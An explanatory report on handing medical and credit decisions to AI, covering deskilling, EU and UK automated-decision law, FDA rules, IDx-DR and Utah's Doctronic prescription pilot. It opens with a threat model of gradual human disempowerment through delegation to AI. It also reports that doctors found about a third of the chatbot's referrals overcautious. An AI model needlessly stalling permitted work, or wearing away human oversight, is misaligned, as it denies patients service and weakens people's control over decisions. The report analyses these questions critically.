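Two of Sharma's co-authors, Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud, had already worked with Jan Kulveit and others on a broader argument. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) claims that people could lose control of their societies through a long series of delegations, each of them reasonable, without any machine seizing power. The argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need them as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences.
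2. As AI does more of this work, institutions will need people less, so strikes, boycotts and protests will have less effect.
3. A company or country that keeps people in charge will fall behind competitors that don't, even if its leaders would prefer to keep them.
4. Losses in one area will make losses in others more likely. Companies that depend little on workers, for instance, could use their wealth to influence the law.

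A government that gets most of its money from taxes on wages has a selfish reason to keep its citizens healthy and educated. If it came to depend on taxes from a few AI companies, that reason would weaken, although no one had voted for the change.

If the argument is right, it is not enough for each delegation to be reversible on its own, as the decide-to-delegate rule requires. A hospital that lets a machine read its scans can hire radiologists from its neighbours if the machine fails, but if every hospital has done the same, there will be no radiologists to hire. Floridi and colleagues described part of this danger in 2018, warning that harms could accumulate and become entrenched as people delegated more functions.

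The argument is a forecast, and its weakest part is the assumption that influence depends so heavily on being economically useful. Pensioners do little paid work, yet politicians in many democracies take their interests seriously because they vote. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in countries whose governments still depend on other people's work, and that no democracy has yet had to manage without it. The forecast also assumes that AI will be able to replace people in almost every role. Studies of radiologists and endoscopists cannot test the forecast because they can show only whether people keep the abilities they would need to reverse a particular decision.

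### Practice, and skills that nobody misses

Practice is an obvious remedy for deskilling. Di Nucci and colleagues note that airlines often ask pilots to land by hand when the autopilot could do it, so that they don't forget how. A hospital could likewise have its radiologists read one scan in ten without the machine. This would take a tenth of the time they used to spend reading scans, but it could also reveal errors that the machine makes with high confidence.

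Practice has to cover the parts of a skill that fade. In 2014 Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still scan the instruments and control the aircraft by hand mostly well, even if they seldom practised. They had more trouble with mental tasks, such as keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising that an instrument had failed. Reading a medical scan is largely a mental task, so the ability to do it may fade faster than the ability to land an aircraft.

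Another reply is that many lost skills are not worth keeping. Doctors once tasted urine to detect diabetes, but they no longer need to because laboratories can measure the sugar. If a machine reads mammograms better than any radiologist, training people to read them might waste years that they could spend with patients. Floridi and colleagues similarly argue that, for jobs in general, the main danger lies in how quickly old skills lose their value and who bears the burden, rather than in their disappearance.

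This reply works if the replacement is dependable or has a backup, but people can misjudge that in advance. The United States Naval Academy stopped teaching navigation by the stars in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was better, and resumed in 2015, partly out of fear that an enemy could disable the satellites. A hospital with two independent machines would need human readers less than a hospital with one.

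Some skills are also needed to judge the machine. Biopsies and later cancers can show whether a machine reads mammograms well, even if no radiologist could match it. Di Nucci and colleagues point out that there is no comparable test of the best treatment for a particular patient, so only experienced oncologists can say whether a recommendation makes sense. If oncologists lost that skill, nobody could tell that the machine had got worse.

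### The long-term data that would decide it

To find out whether AI causes deskilling, researchers could randomly assign clinics to work without AI, to use it all the time, or to use it but hold regular sessions without it. Every six months for several years, all the doctors would examine patients without AI and read the same set of recorded cases. From the recorded cases, researchers could tell whether a fall in detection came from the doctors or from a change in their patients. Detecting a drop in the adenoma detection rate from 28% to 24% would take about 1,900 examinations in each group, and more if doctors differed widely in skill.

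Researchers would also need to turn the machine off for longer periods and measure how quickly performance recovered. If doctors were back to normal within a week, the Polish result would be a warning about the first few days after a system fails. If recovery took a year, a hospital could not claim to be able to take the decision back. The acceptable delay depends on the decision, since screening can sometimes wait a few weeks but a stroke patient cannot wait an hour. Doctors who trained with AI from the start would need a separate comparison, because they might never perform as well as colleagues who learned without it.

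Long-term data on patients would have to cover what they choose as well as how they fare. A hospital could offer women a real choice between the machine, a radiologist and both, tell them the error rates, and ask a year later whether they stood by their decision. It could also record how long those who refused the machine had to wait and how many of their cancers the hospital missed. If the wait grew each year as radiologists left, the women would keep a formal right to refuse, but fewer and fewer of them would be able to wait long enough to use it.

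## Where law and medical practice draw the line

The European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) is a privacy law that has applied since 2018. Under Article 22, people have the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal effects for them or affects them in a similarly significant way. An example in the preamble is the automatic refusal of an online credit application.

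Three exceptions allow an organisation to automate a significant decision: when this is necessary for a contract with the person, when EU or national law authorises it, and when the person explicitly consents. When the organisation relies on a contract or on consent, the person can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the decision. Health data get extra protection. If telling a woman she is well counts as a significant effect, a hospital that let a machine clear mammograms alone would need each woman's explicit consent or a law serving a substantial public interest.

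Article 22's exceptions bring it closer to the decide-to-delegate rule than to the view that some decisions must stay with people. It improves on that rule by giving the power to consent to the person affected, whereas the AI4People version would let a hospital's managers choose for patients. The contract exception gives the person affected less control, since a bank can automate its refusals and the applicant can only appeal. Appeals need not cost much. If a bank refuses 50,000 people a year and 4% of them ask for an hour-long review, the bank needs little more than one extra employee.

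The easiest way to evade Article 22 is to have a person approve the machine's decisions. A bank could have a clerk confirm each of the machine's refusals and then argue that no decision was "solely" automated. European data protection authorities reject this argument in guidelines from 2018, which call for a reviewer with the authority and competence to change the decision. But an applicant cannot tell from a refusal letter whether the clerk ever changes the machine's decisions.

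### When a score counts as the decision

Often one company runs the machine and another makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to lenders. One applicant, turned down by a lender, asked SCHUFA how it had arrived at the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the weight of each factor secret, and argued that the lender had made the decision.

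In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the court reasoned, SCHUFA would owe no explanation because it had decided nothing, and the lender could not give one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal.

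This test depends on what lenders do with a score, so a bank cannot pass it just by adding a clerk to its written procedures. A clerk who refuses 990 of every 1,000 applicants with low scores probably draws strongly on the scores. However, the court set no threshold, and the rate of agreement can be misleading. A clerk who refuses 900 of the 1,000 may have read every file, or may have read none and approved 100 at random. The ruling concerned credit, but if courts applied it to hospitals, a machine's reading of a scan might still count as an automated decision when the radiologist reviewing it almost always accepted the machine's readings.

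### What a company has to explain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a contract worth €10 a month because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet had found the customer too great a risk. The GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. In February 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that this requires the agency to explain, concisely and intelligibly, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Providing a complex formula does not meet this requirement, but telling the customer how far different data would have changed the result might.

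The court also ruled that a company wanting to withhold information as a trade secret must show it to the data protection authority or a court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's.

This is a version of the view that people are owed reasons, and it is close to Vredenburgh's defence of self-advocacy. The burden falls mainly on companies that use black boxes. The court did not forbid black boxes, but their owners may be unable to meet the duty it imposed. A lender with a scoring sheet can state the principles it applied, while a lender that explains its black box with a second, simpler model may be describing principles that the black box never used.

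A company could also comply without helping the customer. Suppose the customer would have passed with either ten years at the same address or €50 less debt. If the company mentions only the address, its explanation is true but gives the customer nothing they can act on this year.

### Oversight and explanation under the AI Act

The EU's AI Act of 2024 also covers decisions in which people take part. Article 14 requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, which the article mentions by name. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

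None of this requires a person to approve each decision, so a radiologist on the loop might be enough. The Act is stricter about systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical features. Two people must normally confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

Article 14 turns the decide-to-delegate rule into a design requirement. Floridi and colleagues asked only that people be able to take a decision back "in principle", whereas the Act requires a working means of doing so. A hospital could still meet much of this requirement on paper with a half-hour course on automation bias, a stop button, and a radiologist who has two seconds per scan. The word "effectively" ought to rule that out, but Article 14 does not require the hospital to count how many errors the radiologist catches and how many she adds. Because vetoes often fail to improve decisions, a regulator cannot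 know whether the oversight works without seeing those numbers.

Article 86 of the EU AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when an organisation uses certain high-risk AI systems to make a decision about them. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The organisation must explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, Article 86 applies even if a person made the final decision.

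The right to an explanation under Article 86 covers listed uses such as credit scoring, public benefits, emergency triage and assistance to judges. It does not cover the mammogram reader, which the Act classes as high-risk because it is a medical device, not because it is on that list. A woman recalled after a scan therefore cannot demand an explanation under the article, though a woman refused a loan can. This division is defensible where a biopsy will soon check the machine's answer, but harder to defend where the machine wrongly clears a woman. Even for loans, a bank might claim to have given the "main elements" by naming income and credit history without saying what was wrong with either.

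Most of this has yet to take effect. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force in July 2026 and postponed the duties for high-risk systems. They will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as credit scoring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Article 86 depends on the same classification of systems, so people may struggle to use it before December 2027. The European Commission has also proposed exempting medical devices from most of the AI Act's high-risk duties, as part of a separate revision of medical device law.

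### Appeal instead of permission

In November 2025 the Commission also proposed rewriting Article 22 of the GDPR, which gives people a right not to be subject to significant automated decisions. The new text would instead state when organisations may make such decisions. The three exceptions would remain, but the contract exception would be easier to use. At present a customer can argue that automation is not "necessary" for a loan that a human could have assessed. Under the proposal, a bank could rely on the exception even in that case. The proposal is separate from the law that changed the AI Act's dates, and the European Parliament and national governments were still considering it in 2026.

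Britain has gone further in allowing automated decisions. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, whose provisions on such decisions took effect in February 2026, organisations no longer need one of the three exceptions to automate most decisions that significantly affect people. They must tell people about the decision, let them comment on it and contest it, and provide human intervention on request. The older restrictions still apply to health records and other sensitive data, so the change does little for a hospital that wants a machine to read scans on its own. The Act also defines a solely automated decision as one with no "meaningful human involvement". This makes it harder to avoid the rules by having a clerk approve the machine's decisions without reviewing them, though ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful.

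A British letting agent can now use a machine to reject tenants without first asking for their consent. This saves time and money for agents and for the tenants they accept, but people whom the machine wrongly rejects now have to notice the mistake and complain. If 1 in 20 of them does, 95% of the errors will remain even if every appeal succeeds.

### Advice that a doctor can check

In the United States, a doctor's ability to check software can determine whether the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates it as a medical device at all. A 2016 law exempts software that meets four conditions:

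- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It displays or analyses medical information.
- It gives recommendations to a health professional.
- The professional can independently review the basis for the recommendations, so that she does not rely primarily on them.

A program that reads a patient's record, lists three suitable antibiotics and cites the guideline behind each could qualify. The mammogram reader analyses images, so it could not qualify however good its explanations were.

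The FDA's January 2026 guidance keeps the fourth condition and recommends that developers describe in plain language the software's inputs, its logic or methods, the data behind it and its test results. Software for urgent decisions generally does not qualify, because the doctor has no time for a review. The FDA relaxed its position on programs that offer a single recommendation. Its 2022 guidance treated them as devices, but the agency now says it does not intend to enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions.

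Under the exemption, the software's reasons and the doctor's power to overrule it take the place of proof that it is accurate. That is sensible for software that recommends antibiotics if the doctor can look up the guideline in a minute. It is riskier for a language model that explains its advice fluently, and doctors often accept wrong advice even when it comes with an explanation. The exemption depends on whether the doctor can review the basis for the advice, so a developer may satisfy it with documentation the doctor never opens. A mediocre program with good documentation may therefore reach patients with less scrutiny than a well-tested program whose reasoning can't be inspected.

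### An eye test that decides alone

The FDA took the opposite approach in April 2018, when it authorised IDx-DR, a test for retinal damage caused by diabetes. Staff at an ordinary clinic photograph the patient's eyes. The software then either refers her to an eye specialist or tells her to come back in a year, and no clinician has to interpret the pictures.

Since no doctor would check the result, the FDA relied on a trial of 900 people with diabetes at ten primary care sites. Among the 819 people whose results researchers could analyse, the software flagged 173 of the 198 with more than mild eye disease and cleared 556 of the 621 without it. Its sensitivity was 87.4% and its specificity 89.5%, above the targets of 85% and 82.5% the researchers had set in advance. The FDA limited the test to adults not already diagnosed with the eye disease, and excluded people with problems such as previous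 eye surgery or persistent vision loss.

This is the view that proven accuracy is enough, with the sort of conditions that London recommends for a validated system. The software gives patients no reasons, but a specialist examines everyone it flags. The drawback is that the 25 people it missed would ordinarily wait another year. That is bad for them if they would otherwise have seen a specialist, but makes little difference if they would otherwise have had no eye examination.

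The trial compared the software with expert graders but did not measure how many people kept their sight. A clinic could therefore use an authorised test as instructed and still prevent very little blindness if the patients it refers cannot get an appointment.

### Renewing prescriptions in Utah

Utah is testing whether a machine can authorise treatment. Its law reserves prescribing for licensed professionals, but since 2024 a state office has been able to waive rules temporarily for companies that want to try out AI. One of them, Doctronic, charges patients $4 to renew a prescription through a chatbot.

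The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026) sets out a 12-month pilot and lists 192 products, including vitamin E, antidepressants, contraceptives, diabetes drugs, blood thinners and flecainide, which treats abnormal heart rhythms. The chatbot can renew an existing prescription for 30, 60 or 90 days. It cannot start a new medicine, change a treatment plan or renew controlled substances.

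The patient first proves her identity and photographs her pill bottle or its label. The software checks a national prescription database for a more recent prescription, then asks about side effects, allergies, other medicines, recent illnesses and laboratory tests. If the case fits the guidelines, the software approves the renewal. If the answers conflict or the case is complicated, the software must pass the request to a doctor. The patient can ask for a human review at any point. The pharmacist sees that the renewal came from an AI system and can send it back to one of Doctronic's doctors.

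Doctors are supposed to withdraw in three phases. They check renewals for the first 250 patients before the pharmacy receives them, and for the next 1,000 patients afterwards. From then on they check 5% to 10% each month. The agreement refers to 250 patients in total, as does *Utah’s Experiment With AI-Driven Prescription Renewals* (2026), a commentary in JAMA Health Forum. Becker's Hospital Review's *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* and Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) describe a more cautious plan, in which doctors check the first 250 requests in each class of medicine. With nine classes on the list, that would mean 2,250 advance checks. The difference could matter to a patient who takes a blood thinner, because those drugs have their own class. If the first 250 patients all wanted blood pressure tablets, hers could be the first blood-thinner prescription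 the machine handled, and the agreement would not require a doctor to see it before she got the drug.

### The medical board's objection

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had started. In April, 11 of its 14 members signed a letter asking the state to suspend the pilot immediately. They argued that every renewal requires a clinical judgement about doses, side effects and interactions, and that patients who keep renewing without that judgement may stay on outdated treatment for years. According to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), none of the five AI specialists who oversaw the programme was a doctor.

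The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) points out that medical professionals had reviewed the plan before launch and that a doctor still approved every renewal. This answered the immediate safety concern, but not the board's objection to the later phases, in which a doctor would review most renewals late or not at all. In June the American College of Physicians (2026) also urged the board to press for physician oversight.

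The board's argument is strongest if doctors reassess patients at each renewal. Doctronic's proposal claims that they often renew prescriptions without any contact with the patient. If so, the chatbot's questions might be more thorough than the check they replace. In May, the state was still considering whether to require the software to consult patients' health records (Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, *Policy Memorandum*, 2026). A patient's own doctor could also lose track of her treatment, because Doctronic does not alert the original prescriber to a renewal (Managed Healthcare Executive, 2026). The doctor has to find the renewal in the prescription database or hear about it from the patient.

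### What the results show

When Doctronic applied, it told the state that its AI's treatment plans had matched those of doctors in 99.2% of 500 cases. Both of the company's founders co-wrote the study behind that figure, and the cases were urgent-care consultations, not prescription renewals. The AI's leading diagnosis matched the doctor's in only 81% of them. Different diagnoses can lead to the same treatment, so the figures are compatible, but the higher one is weak evidence that the software can spot a patient who should stop taking a drug.

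In May, the state published results from the pilot's first five months. TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot* gives them as percentages, which work out roughly as follows for every 1,000 requests.

| What the AI did | Requests | Doctor agreed | Doctor disagreed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommended renewal | 720 | 655 | 65 (wanted more information) |
| Passed the case to a doctor | 280 | 193 | 87 (thought this overcautious) |

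The doctors wanted more information in 9% of recommended renewals, so they were evidently not approving everything the machine sent them. A second doctor reviewed those cases, and Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* reports that at least one doctor was satisfied in 97% of recommended renewals. The second doctor saw only those cases, however, so the second review could raise the agreement rate but not lower it. If the first doctor had approved a renewal after missing a dangerous interaction, it would still have counted as a success.

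All the reviewers worked for Doctronic and judged the information the AI had collected. A doctor who reads that a patient has no side effects cannot tell whether the chatbot asked about the right ones. The state has since started an independent evaluation and, according to the State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, removed one drug from the list.

There is little evidence on patients' health so far. About three months in, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* noted that neither Doctronic nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. In analyses that Doctronic supplied, disagreements between the AI and doctors carried a "minor-to-moderate" risk at most. Outside testers who tried to trick the system had found possible weaknesses. The office also said it had no robust evidence of benefits yet. Doctronic claims there have been no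 adverse events, but the AI completed fewer than 600 of 2,317 requests between January and September, according to company data cited by Nonalgorithmic. Even if none of 600 patients came to serious harm, the true rate could plausibly be as high as 1 in 200.

### Who was still checking

News reports in January described an AI that renewed prescriptions without a doctor, but later sources describe something more cautious. The last of these, Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026), is a Hungarian news article and weaker evidence than the state's own statements.

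| 2026 | Who approved renewals | Source |
|---|---|---|
| April | A doctor, every time | Utah Department of Commerce |
| Early July | A doctor, every time, with full automation expected soon | ABC News |
| About August | Doctors "in the loop", still phase one | Fierce Healthcare |
| October | A doctor, every time | Origo |

The pilot therefore tested decision support for at least its first seven months, and probably for ten. A doctor may well have also approved the requests that the AI "completed". The safety record from that period reflects the combined work of the AI and the doctors, so it cannot show how the AI would perform alone. The plan for phase two is also unsettled. Under the agreement, doctors review every renewal soon after the AI issues it, but Fierce Healthcare reports that the company will sample 10% of cases.

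Once doctors stop approving renewals in advance, Doctronic's pilot will be hard to fit within the FDA's exemption, which covers recommendations to a health professional who can review them. The company's executives regard their AI as practising medicine, which the states regulate. They would not tell the Associated Press whether they had asked the FDA for permission. The agency has signalled that it does not plan to intervene, according to KUER's *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). The AI could then renew a patient's prescription without the FDA having reviewed the system for that use or a doctor having approved the renewal.

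### The October expansion

On 5 October Utah announced three more health care AI pilots and agreements that let its two largest health systems propose their own. August AI plans to renew prescriptions for about 148 medicines, starting with lower-risk ones, according to FOX 13 News' *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators*. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) reports that Expect Fitness will use AI to draft exercise plans for women with pelvic health problems, and that licensed physical therapists will review the plans at first.

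Nolla Health's pilot goes further than Doctronic's because its AI can write a first prescription. The AI photographs a patient's face, scores the acne and chooses among eight creams and gels. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reports that a doctor will check prescriptions in advance for the first 100 patients and weekly for the next 400, then at least 10% each month. The likely side effects, such as redness and peeling, are mild, so a late check can still correct most mistakes.

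The state seems to have learned from the dispute over Doctronic. Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a doctor chosen by the board will oversee the reviews. Outside evaluators will assess the new products. Officials justify the expansion partly by citing a staff shortage. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reported that an executive at one of the health systems expects up to 40% of today's providers to retire by 2035.

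Utah's approach combines revocable delegation with the view that proven accuracy is enough. The state or the company can end Doctronic's pilot at any time, patients have to consent, and the AI is supposed to gain independence in phases, based on its performance. But Doctronic's safety protocol lists measures, such as how often doctors agree with the AI, and sets no minimum scores for moving to the next phase. The state could therefore approve the next phase after a poor result without breaking the protocol.

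It is also uncertain who will be held responsible for mistakes. The agreement preserves patients' right to sue Doctronic, and the company has malpractice insurance. But TechTarget reported that the health law scholar Michelle Mello found the contract unclear about the company's accountability. The state has since had the terms clarified. Nolla's prescriptions will carry a clinician's name even when no clinician wrote them. If that clinician sees one prescription in ten, and only after the patient has started using the cream, the clinician could be blamed for mistakes they had no chance to prevent.
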